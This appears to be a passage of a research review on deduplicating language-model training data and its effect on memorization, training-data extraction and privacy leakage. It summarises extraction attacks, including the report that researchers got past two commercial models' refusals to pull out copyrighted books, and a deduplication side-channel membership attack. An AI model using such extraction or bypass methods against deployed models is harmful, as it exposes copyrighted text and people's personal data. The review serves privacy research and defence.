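Combining sources can also reintroduce duplicates, because developers commonly deduplicate each source separately, as *SlimPajama-DC* points out. The RefinedWeb developers processed their crawls in parts and removed from each later part any pages whose web addresses they had already kept. This removes pages the crawler revisited, but not copies at other addresses.

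A narrow selection from a large data set may still contain many copies. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes selecting manufacturing pages from FineWeb, then removing about 80% of them with MinHash and semantic deduplication. Some of the removed pages were probably similar in meaning but not copies. *Zyda-2* (2024) reports a cluster of nearly a million low-quality documents in DCLM, apparently from advertisements. DCLM's developers had deduplicated it in ten separate parts, but keeping one copy per part would leave at most ten, so the split alone cannot explain the cluster. Either the original method missed most of the matches or the later search grouped documents too loosely.

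Machine-written versions of a document are harder to count. If a developer has a model rephrase each document five times, a search for exact copies may find only the original, even though all six versions contain the same telephone number. Developers should record which original each rewrite came from, or they may delete a document after a complaint and leave its rewrites in the training set.

### One copy, a cap or a lower repeat count

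Developers can cap the number of copies of a document, or keep one copy and repeat it less often than it occurred on the web, a form of down-weighting. Both options fall between keeping every copy and keeping only one. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports deduplicating the web data and then repeating documents according to how many copies had been found. The table compares this rule with a cap of four copies.

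| Copies found | Keep all | Keep one | Cap at four | K2-V2 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Both rules remove the extreme repetition. However, if a document has two copies, the K2-V2 rule repeats it three times, so the model trains on it more often than it would without deduplication. The most copied documents also still get the most exposures.

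The FineWeb2 developers disagree with giving the highest repeat counts to the most copied documents, because those tend to be of lower quality, as do many documents with no copies. Instead, they measured what share of the documents at each cluster size their quality filters removed. Sizes with an above-average share got a repeat count of 1, the size with the smallest share got 10, and the others got counts in between. This generally improved the models. But if the size that got 10 is itself below ten, the model trains on those documents more often than they occurred in the original data.

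Copy counts can also help a developer choose good documents without repeating them. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compares several ways of reducing trillions of tokens to billions. Keeping copies in their original proportions scored 34.1 on one set of tests, compared with 41.7 for global deduplication. Selecting documents with at least seven copies and then keeping one of each scored 45.8. For such a large reduction, taking the highest-quality documents without repeating any worked best. A developer concerned about privacy can therefore get much of the benefit of copy counts without training on the same document more than once.

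### What a repeated passage may carry

Lee and colleagues raise two objections to removing as much repetition as possible. One is the loss of author credits, mentioned earlier. The other is that some tasks, such as answering questions without looking anything up, require memorized facts. A developer may also want a model to memorize exact words, such as a quotation from a public figure.

The attribution problem is mainly a reason to be careful about cutting passages out of documents, because removing whole duplicate documents leaves the credit in the remaining copy. When removing passages, a developer can exempt bylines, citations and licence notices. Masking them is less suitable because the model would not learn to produce the credit.

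Deduplication is less likely to weaken a model's knowledge of well-known facts, because many independently written pages state them and survive deduplication. It is more likely to weaken knowledge of facts that occur mostly in copies of one text, such as the details of a little-known law. A developer can teach such facts by repeating a reviewed reference collection a few times. This gives more control than keeping all web copies and hoping that the useful ones outnumber the advertisements and private details.

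### Settings for public and private data

The following settings are starting points, since no study has compared complete sets of rules on both quality and leakage.

| Decision | Public web corpus | Private records |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Remove across all sources | Remove across all sources, including archives and attachments |
| Near-duplicates | MinHash at a similarity of about 0.8, across all crawls if possible | A lower threshold, with people checking samples |
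| Repeated passages | Runs of at least 50 tokens, with exemptions for attribution | Shorter runs, plus a search for names and identifying numbers |
| Copies to keep | One, or up to four for reviewed documents | One |
| Total exposures from upsampling and epochs | About four for most good sources | One if possible |

For a public web corpus, the first priority is to remove the largest clusters of duplicates, which add the most repetition and often contain advertisements or templates. Developers should pair global deduplication with a good quality filter so that low-quality unique text does not replace the removed copies. Much stricter matching is rarely worthwhile for the whole corpus because it deletes too much useful text. Developers can apply stricter rules to pages with personal details and exclude those pages from any upsampling.

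Small trial runs can help choose the repeat counts, but only if they repeat the data as often as the full run will. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) found that trials that didn't match the full run's repetition pointed to the wrong mix of sources. If the full run will go through a reference collection four times, the trial should go through a subset of it four times too.

Private records, such as emails, support messages and medical notes, justify stricter rules because one leak can harm a person, while removing a duplicate usually loses little. Passwords and other secrets should be removed before deduplication, which would still leave one copy of each. Passage matching matters more here than on the web because each reply in an email thread may quote all the earlier messages. The first message in a thread of ten can therefore appear in ten different documents.

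A lower threshold can also remove distinct records that look alike. Two patients' forms may differ only in the name and a test result, and deleting one loses a real case. Private collections are often small enough for staff to review a sample of these matches. If the test results matter, staff can keep both forms and remove the names.

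## Whether deduplicated models leak less

Removing duplicates made the models that Lee and colleagues trained on C4 copy roughly ten times less training text, but made almost no difference in the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. Five of the main comparisons use only these two sets of models, so together they count as only two training experiments.

### A large drop in the C4 models

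Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion weights each. One used the original C4, one a version without near-duplicate documents, and one a version without repeated 50-token passages. Training made about two passes over each dataset. The researchers generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt and measured the share of output tokens in runs of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data.

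| Training data | Copied share after one epoch | Copied share after two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one epoch, removing duplicate documents cut copying by a factor of 10, and removing repeated passages cut it by a factor of 14. After two epochs, the factors were 6 and 9. The reductions shrank because the deduplicated models copied more after the second epoch while the original model, for unclear reasons, copied less. The study had only one model of this size for each data set, so some of these changes may be chance variation between training runs.

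The researchers also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of documents. When the document had duplicates in the training data, the original model wrote something close to the true continuation more than 40% of the time. The deduplicated models came closer to the true continuation on documents that had duplicates before deduplication than on unique ones. The researchers took this as a sign that stricter deduplication might be necessary.

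Kandpal and colleagues tested two of the same models, one trained on the original data and one trained on the data with repeated passages removed. In a million samples, the original model produced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character sequences from its training data and the deduplicated one 68,090, about 21 times fewer. A long copied passage contains many overlapping sequences of this length, so these are not counts of separate documents.

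They then tested how well an attacker could tell the copied sequences in the model's output from the new text. Each of their three scores compares the model's confidence in a text with another measure of how predictable the text is.

| What the score compares the model with | AUC, original model | AUC, deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|
| A second language model | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| A file compression program | 0.76 | 0.67 |
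| The same model on the text in lower case | 0.86 | 0.68 |

The best score barely changed, but the attack as a whole became much weaker because there was less copied text to find. Suppose a model writes a million passages, of which 1,000 are copies, and a test detects half the copies with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 500 copies and about 1,000 new passages, so one flagged passage in three is a copy. If deduplication cuts the number of copies to 50 and the test works just as well, it flags 25 copies and still about 1,000 new passages, so only one flagged passage in 41 is a copy.

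The AUC figures also come from different texts, since each model copied its own set of sequences. Kandpal and colleagues suspect that the few texts a deduplicated model still copies are unusual in a way that makes them easy to recognize. The nearly unchanged AUC does not show that any particular text remained as exposed as before.

Carlini and colleagues (2022) prompted the C4 models with the actual openings of training passages. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the original model completed 3.6%, while the model trained without repeated passages completed 1.2%. Deduplication reduced extraction of passages with up to about 100 copies but made no difference for those with more. Passages with at least 408 copies had the highest extraction rate.

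The researchers attribute this to the deduplication missing some versions of the most repeated passages. This fits the evidence that altered copies survive, but the researchers did not test it. The most repeated passages may also be the easiest to predict. Giving the same prompts to a model trained on unrelated data, as the researchers did in their experiments on the Pile, would help distinguish the two explanations.

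It also matters whether the deduplication left one copy of each repeated passage. Lee and colleagues describe removing the shared text from one of two matching documents, while Carlini and colleagues describe deleting every 50-token string that occurred more than once. If one copy remained, the model trained on it twice, once in each epoch. If no copy remained, any memorization must have come from altered copies or shorter fragments.

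### Almost no drop in the Pythia models

EleutherAI trained each size of Pythia in two versions, one on the Pile and one on a deduplicated copy of it. For *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of its training sequences and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. The largest model, with 12 billion weights, did this for 1.62% of the sequences. The deduplicated models memorized only slightly less than the originals.

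This small difference is weaker evidence for deduplication than it seems, because the researchers measured each model against its own training data. In the original Pile, a memorized licence with 1,000 copies can count up to 1,000 times. Removing 999 of those copies would lower the memorized share even if the model could still reproduce the licence word for word.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* compares the same pairs of models when they generate text with little prompting. The researchers generated a billion tokens from each model, starting every sample from a short random snippet of Wikipedia, and looked for exact 50-token matches with the training data.

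| Model | Rate of copying | Distinct sequences found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, original | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4,366,732 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4,147,688 |
| Pythia 6.9B, original | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6,762,021 |
| Pythia 6.9B, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6,761,831 |

Both deduplicated models copied at a higher rate than the originals, but the estimated total number of extractable sequences was 5% lower for the smaller model and practically the same for the larger one.

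The copying rate and the total number of distinct sequences copied can move in opposite directions because only the rate counts repeats. A model that writes the same licence a thousand times has a higher rate than one that writes 500 different private letters once each, although the second leaks far more. The deduplicated 1.4B model copied 28% more often than the original but produced only 3% more distinct sequences, so more of its copying was repetition.

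The estimated total depends on how often new sequences were still turning up. A standard method for this, the Good–Turing estimate, starts from a simple ratio:

chance that the next copied sequence is new ≈ (sequences seen exactly once) / (all copied sequences seen, counting repeats)

If a model has produced 1,000 copied sequences and 200 of them appeared only once, the next copied sequence has about a 20% chance of being new. The researchers repeatedly applied a refined version of this estimate to predict how many distinct sequences would eventually appear. If a model produces the same sequences more often, a smaller share of them appear only once, so its predicted total is lower, even if it has produced slightly more distinct sequences so far.

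These totals are rough lower bounds. For GPT-J, the method predicted about 3.6 million distinct sequences from a billion tokens of output, but the researchers found more than 30 million when they generated 500 times as much. The estimates for two closely related models may be off by similar amounts, but a 5% difference between them is too small to rely on. Deduplication therefore seems to have made little measurable difference to how much text this attack could extract from Pythia.

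### Why the two sets of models disagree

The two deduplication efforts may have removed different kinds of repetition. Pythia's developers compared whole documents, which leaves repeated passages in documents that otherwise differ. But removing whole documents from C4 cut copying almost as much as removing passages did, so this difference alone cannot explain the disagreement. It could still matter if passages shared between different documents make up more of the repetition in the Pile than in C4. None of the five studies removed repeated passages from the Pile and retrained a model to test this.

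Biderman and colleagues suggest that extra epochs cancelled the benefit of deduplication. Both versions of Pythia were trained on the same number of tokens, so the deduplicated version went through its smaller data set about 1.5 times. Lee and colleagues instead trained every model for about two epochs, so their deduplicated models saw slightly fewer tokens than the model trained on the original data.

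The C4 results test this idea indirectly. A full second epoch raised copying by 40% in the model trained without near-duplicate documents and by 22% in the one trained without repeated passages, but both still copied far less than the original model. Half an extra epoch therefore seems too little to cancel a tenfold reduction, unless results on the Pile differ greatly from those on C4. Researchers could check this more directly by comparing Pythia checkpoints from around the end of the first pass through the deduplicated data, about 97 million training sequences into the run, using test passages that both the regular and deduplicated models had trained on by then.

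The benefit of deduplication depends on the type of prompt. On the C4 models, deduplication cut unprompted copying by a factor of 6 to 14. When Carlini and colleagues prompted with the true openings of passages, the factor was 3 for passages with fewer than 35 copies, and there was no benefit above about 100 copies. One likely reason is that a model given the true opening does not have to produce it. The two tests used different samples of text, so the comparison is not exact. Prompting with true openings could also partly explain why Biderman and colleagues found only a small effect, but it does not explain why Pythia showed no clear drop in copying when generating text almost unprompted.

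It is also unclear which texts the researchers compared the models' output with. The main text of *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* describes matching each open model's output against its own training set, but the caption of the results table names a nine-terabyte collection that combines four large data sets, including the Pile. This choice can affect the result. Suppose deduplication keeps the *Orrin Gazette* version of a page and removes a slightly different one, and the model then writes a sentence exactly as it stood in the removed version. Only a search of the original data would find that sentence, so matching the deduplicated model only against its own data makes deduplication look better. Lee and colleagues describe a match only as text "exactly contained in the training data", which leaves the same question open for the C4 models. Rerunning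 both comparisons against the original data would resolve the uncertainty.

Absolute rates from different studies are not comparable. Lee and colleagues found that more than 5% of the tokens GPT-Neo 1.3B generated were part of a 50-token match with the Pile. The later study gives 0.160% for the same model. It discarded repetitive output, such as lists of numbers and blank space, and prompted the model differently. Nobody has worked out how much each difference contributes to the gap.

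The effect of prompting is therefore the best supported of these explanations. Extra epochs look too weak on their own, and the choice of matching data is untested. The Hubble experiment established the link between copies and memorization by assigning copies at random, so the disagreement is only about how much a particular deduplication program achieves on a particular data set. The tenfold reduction in the C4 models may not carry over to another model.

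### Whole books in open-weight models

Studies of finished models show how much repeated text recent models can reproduce, although they cannot compare training with and without deduplication. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They chose half of the books at random. The other half included popular titles, obscure ones, and books by authors who had sued Meta.

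The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. At every position, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated its chance of producing the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that chance was at least 0.1%, then measured how much of the book these passages covered.

Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books by this measure, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few books almost completely. The table shows how much of two novels each model could reproduce with the minimum chance raised to 1%. All three models had trained on Books3.

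| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B at the 0.1% threshold, but an average over the collection hides how extractable some individual books are. Starting from just the first few words of the *Harry Potter* book, the researchers got the model to write out almost the entire text. The output's similarity to the original was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

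The study includes good checks against false positives. The researchers ran the same procedure on Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, and ran the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. In the results shown for one of the new books, only the copyright notice and well-known quotations passed the threshold. The chance of producing any other passage was below one in a quadrillion.

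These figures are lower bounds because the procedure requires exact matches and gives the model fairly short openings. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token openings and nearly 80% with 800-token openings. The 200 books are a tiny and partly hand-picked share of Books3, so the results do not show what fraction of all books a model has memorized.

### Whole books in commercial models

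Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. They counted only text that matched a book in stretches of at least 100 words, in the right order, with at most small gaps. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

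| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest matching stretch, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of each of four books, two of them still in copyright in the United States. Most of the other attempts extracted no more than 10% of a book, but even the 4.0% from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words. Extracting the *Harry Potter* text cost between $1.37 and about $120, depending on the model.

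Two of the models refused to continue the book until the researchers got past their safeguards. The other two continued it when asked. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended, and extracted none of its text. They also could not extract an older romance novel from any of the models.

The table does not rank the models by how much they memorize, because the researchers used different settings for each one and mostly report the best single run. They advise against such comparisons. GPT-4.1's low score partly reflects refusals, since it stopped at the end of the first chapter but produced more of several books when the researchers started again from later chapters. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

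### What the books reveal about duplication

Neither study can show that duplicates caused a model to memorize a book. A popular novel may enter the training data through several pirated collections, in British and American editions, as a scan and as an e-book, and through thousands of pages that quote it. The developer may also have repeated a collection of books on purpose because the writing is good. An outsider might not be able to tell a model trained on many versions of a novel from one trained many times on a single version.

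Some of the results do suggest that repetition led to memorization. The only passages that Cooper and colleagues could extract from Phi 4 in one book of essays were famous quotations, including lines from the Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest models they tested had all memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, which many websites quote. Three of those models came from companies that do not disclose whether they trained on Books3, so those three may never have trained on the whole novel.

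Popularity by itself seems a less likely cause. In the Hubble experiment, models memorized passages from popular and obscure books about equally easily when each had the same number of copies, though the largest model had only 8 billion weights. The gap between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* in Llama 3.1 70B therefore probably comes mainly from how often the model trained on each text. Model size also matters, since smaller Llama models memorized less of most books.

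Newer Llama models generally memorized more of these books than older ones of similar size, although Meta trained all of them on Books3. The cause could be more copies of the books, more epochs or some other change in training. Meta could find out by counting how often each of the 200 books appeared in the final training mix and comparing the counts with the extraction results.

Outsiders can attempt a weaker test by checking whether a model reproduces passages from a book more often when they occur on many public web pages than when they are equally predictable but occur on none. Training on the book will usually have repeated both kinds of passage equally often, so a large difference would suggest that web copies matter. The test would still not show whether the developer had removed duplicates, because quotations a few sentences long often survive deduplication.

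The extraction rate of a released model therefore does not prove whether its developer deduplicated the training data or whether deduplication worked. Refusals, output filters, fewer training epochs or the absence of the book from the training data could all produce a low rate.

### The minimum evidence for a claim

A developer who claims that deduplication reduced leakage should be able to show all of the following.

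| Evidence | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Two models that differ only in deduplication, with the number of tokens and epochs for each | Other changes in training can raise or lower memorization |
| Counts of how often the final training mix repeats the tested texts | Upsampling and extra epochs can restore the repetition |
| Test passages from the original data, grouped by their original number of copies | A random sample contains few of the passages most at risk |
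| Results without a prompt and with true openings, including many attempts per passage | Each test finds text that the other misses |
| Both the rate of copying and the number of distinct texts copied | A model can copy more often while revealing little new text |
| Exact and close matches for both models against the original data | The deduplicated data may lack the version that a model reproduces |
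| The same tests on comparable texts from outside the training set | Models can complete some predictable text without having memorized it |
| Margins of error, with more than one training run if possible | Two runs on the same data can give different results |

Deduplication leaves less data, which makes it harder to compare a model trained on the deduplicated set fairly with one trained on the original. If both models train on the same number of tokens, the deduplicated one goes through its data more often. If both train for the same number of epochs, it trains on fewer tokens. The cleanest solution is to replace the removed copies with new text from the same sources, which keeps both tokens and epochs equal. When new text isn't available, the developer can run the comparison both ways and report both results.

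Training a large model twice, with and without deduplication, is expensive, so most developers will have to compare smaller models. Small models can show whether deduplication has an effect, but they cannot show that a large model won't leak a particular text. In the Pythia series, the model with 1.4 billion weights had memorized only 55% of the sequences that the 12-billion-weight model memorized, and the smallest, with 70 million weights, had memorized 20%. The largest model had also memorized almost everything the smaller ones had, so a leak in a small trial model reliably warns of one in the large model, but the large model may also leak texts that the small one did not.

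Testing the large model partway through training has the same weakness. About a sixth of the way through training, Pythia 12B had memorized only half of the early sequences that it could reproduce at the end. The developer should therefore repeat the extraction tests on the finished model, even without an equivalent model trained without deduplication for comparison.

Each type of extraction test finds memorized passages that the other misses. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* compares the two on GPT-J, using 16,647 passages from the Pile. One test prompts the model with a passage's true opening, and the other generates several hundred billion tokens without true openings. Both tests recovered 1,799 of the passages. The first recovered another 3,211, more than half of all those found, and the second recovered 618 that the first missed.

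A result of zero also needs a margin of error. If a model completes none of n independently chosen passages, the highest true rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

If the model completes none of 1,000 test passages, the true completion rate could still be 0.3%, which would be 30,000 messages in a collection of 10 million private messages. The developer should consider the collection's size when choosing the sample size, and test known sensitive texts individually.

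Developers should claim only what their tests showed. In an invented example, a developer compares two pairs of 1-billion-weight models trained for one epoch. It reports that deduplication cut the rate of exact completion from 3% to 1% for passages that originally had 2 to 35 copies, with no clear change for passages that had more than 100. An auditor can check each part of that report. Without such a comparison, a developer can say how many copies the deduplication program removed, but not how much less the model leaks.

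## Personal data and secrets

Deduplication protects personal data less well than it protects long passages. A telephone number or password is short, can appear in otherwise unrelated documents, and can harm someone even if it leaks only once. The experiments on the C4 models measured copied runs of 50 tokens or 400 characters, so they do not show whether deduplicated models leak fewer telephone numbers.

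### Why copies of personal data remain

Suppose Marta's phone number appears in a newsletter, a sailing club's contact list and an advertisement for a used dinghy. The three pages share almost no text except her name and number, so neither MinHash nor a search for repeated 50-token passages would match them. All three still train the model to link her name with that number.

A developer can find this kind of repetition by searching for the personal data itself. A program can pick out strings that look like telephone numbers or email addresses, convert each to a standard form, and count the documents that contain it. A telephone number on 10,000 pages probably belongs to a company, while one on three pages may be someone's home number, so a high count does not mean high risk. The resulting list is also sensitive, and hashing the telephone numbers would not protect them, because anyone with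 the list could hash all ten million seven-digit numbers and compare the results.

Even a perfect search for copies normally leaves one behind, and the model may train on that one several times.

### Recovering facts from biographies

The Hubble models provide the clearest evidence on personal data in large-scale training, because their developers randomly chose how many copies of each text to include. Wei and colleagues used a template to write biographies of invented people, each with a nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and long random identifier. They then tried to recover one fact at a time. In some tests the attacker knew all the other facts, and in others only the person's name. The model either picked one of 10 to 15 possible answers or wrote its own.

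The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens gave the right answer almost every time for biographies with 16 copies when the attacker knew most of the other facts about the person. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker had only a name. A former colleague who knows where someone was born and studied is therefore a greater threat than a stranger who knows only their name.

Results also varied by type of data. The models reproduced email addresses accurately with every kind of prompt. They could complete the random identifier when prompted with the full biography preceding it, but after only a name, they continued with a generic sentence. Given the name and nationality, they chose the right occupation less than half the time, even at copy counts where they got most other facts right almost every time. An audit that tests only one type of data can miss leaks of another type from the same document.

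Models that had never trained on the biographies could sometimes guess a nationality from a name, so a correct answer does not always come from memorization. Auditors should therefore ask the same questions about comparable people who are not in the training data.

### Copies in different words

Wei and colleagues also trained 1B and 8B models on biographies in which every copy had different wording. Another language model wrote the versions, and a program checked that each still contained all the facts.

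Rewording made a fact slightly harder to recover for an attacker who knew all the others. In the 8B models, accuracy fell from 100% with exact copies to 89% with paraphrases. But when the attacker had only a name and the biographies had many copies, the 8B model trained on paraphrases gave more correct answers than the one trained on exact copies. The researchers suggest that exact repetition teaches the model a fixed string, while varied wording teaches it facts it can retrieve when asked new questions.

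The finding comes from one model of each size and depends on the type of test. For example, the researchers could not get the 1B paraphrase model to write out the facts. It still shows why removing only identical copies protects personal data poorly. If twenty newspapers describe the same arrest in their own words and all name the suspect's street, exact deduplication removes none of the articles. These reworded accounts may be the kind of repetition that makes it easiest for a stranger who knows only the suspect's name to get the street from the model.

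### Leaks after fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller collection of documents, such as customer messages or medical notes. Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) point out in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* that these collections are often small and private, which increases the risk from extraction.

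In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026), Noor, Lyu and Jiang measured how many copies of an email address or telephone number the training data must contain for a fine-tuned model to leak it. They inserted 800 such values into the training data, each between 1 and 50 times, and trained for three epochs. They then prompted the model with the text that came before each value. The table shows the lowest number of copies tested at which they extracted at least half the values.

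| Model | Ordinary training | With gradient clipping | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | Not reached |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | Not reached |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | Not reached |
| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

Gradient clipping limits how much any one example can change the model at each training step. Differential privacy also adds random noise, and when it was used, the researchers extracted nothing.

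Of two models of about the same size, one needed 10 copies and the other 50, so there is no universal safe number. The test also favoured the attacker, because part of the fine-tuning taught the models to output personal data. However, only 80 of the values had 50 copies, and extracting none of 80 is still consistent with a true extraction rate of nearly 4%.

An attacker does not need to know the exact text that precedes a personal detail in the training data to extract it. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned models on medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details, then tried to recover a named person's email address, city or date of birth. Their method compares each possible answer's probability after a description of the person with its probability after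 a general prompt such as "The date of birth is", which corrects for answers that are probable for anyone. Even limited knowledge of the person's symptoms or legal dispute could substantially improve the attack.

Incomplete masking can increase memorization. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a 20-billion-weight model to label bank customers' messages by what the customer wanted. Some training examples contained a four-digit code in the reply. When the customer's message also contained the code, the model learned to copy it from there and barely memorized it. Median exposure stayed below 1.2 out of a maximum of 13.3, even after 64 repetitions. When the researchers replaced the code in the message with "[redacted]" but left it in the reply, median exposure reached the maximum by 16 repetitions, because the model could no longer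 copy the code and had to remember it. Developers who mask personal data in the input therefore need to mask it in the expected answer too.

### Harm without memorization

A model can also expose people without having memorized anything about them. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes how a model can infer someone's age or location from ordinary text, an AI agent can pass private documents to the wrong person, and a research tool can gather scattered facts from the web. In one example, ChatGPT found the name of a person's cat in a hidden comment on a web page. Such details can help an attacker answer account security questions.

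One paper examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences and found that 92% dealt with memorization or with cryptographic protection of users' chats. It argues that other risks are more urgent. This judgement about priorities does not make extraction any less harmful to the people it affects.

In the Hubble study, Wei and colleagues tested whether models could draw inferences from memorized text. They trained models on chats, then gave them a description of a participant and ten usernames to choose from. For chats with 64 copies in the training data, the 8B model picked the right username up to 34% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The description was not in the training data, so masking the facts in it would not have protected the participant.

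Fine-tuning can also make models share users' information inappropriately. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found this effect after fine-tuning on apparently harmless data, such as emotional conversations or code that prints internal variables. The models still did well on standard safety tests. Deduplication does not address the problem, since the shared information comes from the current user or connected tools.

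### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. For any possible outcome, such as an attacker correctly guessing Marta's number, the guarantee is:

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails. Developers usually achieve the guarantee with DP-SGD. At each training step, it calculates the change that each example would make to the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes, and adds enough random noise to hide the effect of one example.

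Copies weaken differential privacy because the method limits the influence of each copy separately. Ten copies of a record can together change the model ten times as much as one, while the added noise stays the same. Kandpal and colleagues therefore conclude that developers still need to deduplicate when they use differential privacy.

Applying the guarantee to one copy after another shows how quickly it weakens. With two copies, the limit becomes:

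P(with both copies) ≤ e^ε × [e^ε × P(with neither) + δ] + δ = e^(2ε) × P(with neither) + (1 + e^ε) × δ

When a record appears k times in the training data, the ε of its differential privacy guarantee grows to kε, and δ grows to at most k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) gives the bound on δ without ε in the exponent, which is valid only if ε is at most 1. With either bound, the guarantee is useful only for small groups of records, as the paper concludes.

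The table applies the formula with ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It assumes that an attacker would guess Marta's number correctly once in ten million tries if the training data did not contain it.

| Copies of the record | Total ε | Highest possible chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 2 | 4 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 7 | 14 | 12% |
| 10 | 20 | No limit |

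At ten copies, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which is no limit at all. These limits describe the worst case, and real leakage can be far lower. Noor and colleagues used ε = 5 with up to 50 copies, for a total ε of up to 250, and extracted nothing. Their result is evidence that the noise stopped the attacks they tried, but not that the formal guarantee protected the repeated values.

### VaultGemma and the unit of protection

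A stated ε means little unless the unit it protects is also stated. Google applied differential privacy throughout the initial training of VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee with an ε of at most 2 and the δ used in the table above. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which can contain several short documents or part of a long one.

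The guarantee covers repeated training on the same sequence, because the developers calculated ε for the whole run of 100,000 steps. It does not cover copies in other sequences, which count as separate units. The developers sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times but fewer than three times for most sources. For a notice that appears in seven sequences, the total ε is 14. Copies of the notice on other websites would raise ε further.

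Sinha and colleagues tested about a million training samples by prompting the model with 50 tokens from each and checking whether its next 50 matched the original text. They detected no memorization, even when they allowed small differences. Every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy showed some. The result is encouraging, but the researchers did not select samples for heavy repetition. The test can also miss a memorized telephone number that the model repeats in a new sentence.

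The protection greatly reduced the model's quality. VaultGemma scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8 for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of similar size. Its developers say it is about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that differential privacy greatly reduced leakage in some fine-tuning settings but could make training unstable.

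A developer can instead treat all of one person's records as a single unit. If a person can have ten records and the total ε should be 2, each record needs an ε of 0.2, which requires much more noise. Even then, the guarantee may not cover what other people write about that person. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that private information in language often has no clear boundary or single owner. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar problem with information shared in groups of unknown size. If five relatives mention Marta's illness in their emails, protecting each relative separately does not fully protect her.

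Segal and colleagues propose a different guarantee for fine-tuned models and observed no loss of quality in their tests. Their method combines two models so that the result stays close to both. If only one has memorized a record, the other limits what the combination reveals. Copies can defeat this method as well, because if both models trained on a copy of Marta's record, both may have memorized her number. Developers should therefore remove copies before dividing the data between the models.

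### When deduplication reveals who is in the data

Deduplication can create a privacy leak because whether it removes one record depends on which other records are in the dataset. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues showed this with image classifiers in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Their attacker wants to know whether a certain picture is in the training set, and plants a copy of it with a wrong label. If the deduplication program deletes every copy of a matching picture, the planted copy is deleted only if the original is there. The attacker then tests whether the trained model learned the wrong label.

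This attack identified 98% of the pictures that were in the training set, with a false positive rate of 0.01%. A standard membership test identified 2.7% of them. Keeping one copy of a duplicated picture instead of deleting every copy reduced the attack's success rate to about 41%, since the planted copy was sometimes the one kept.

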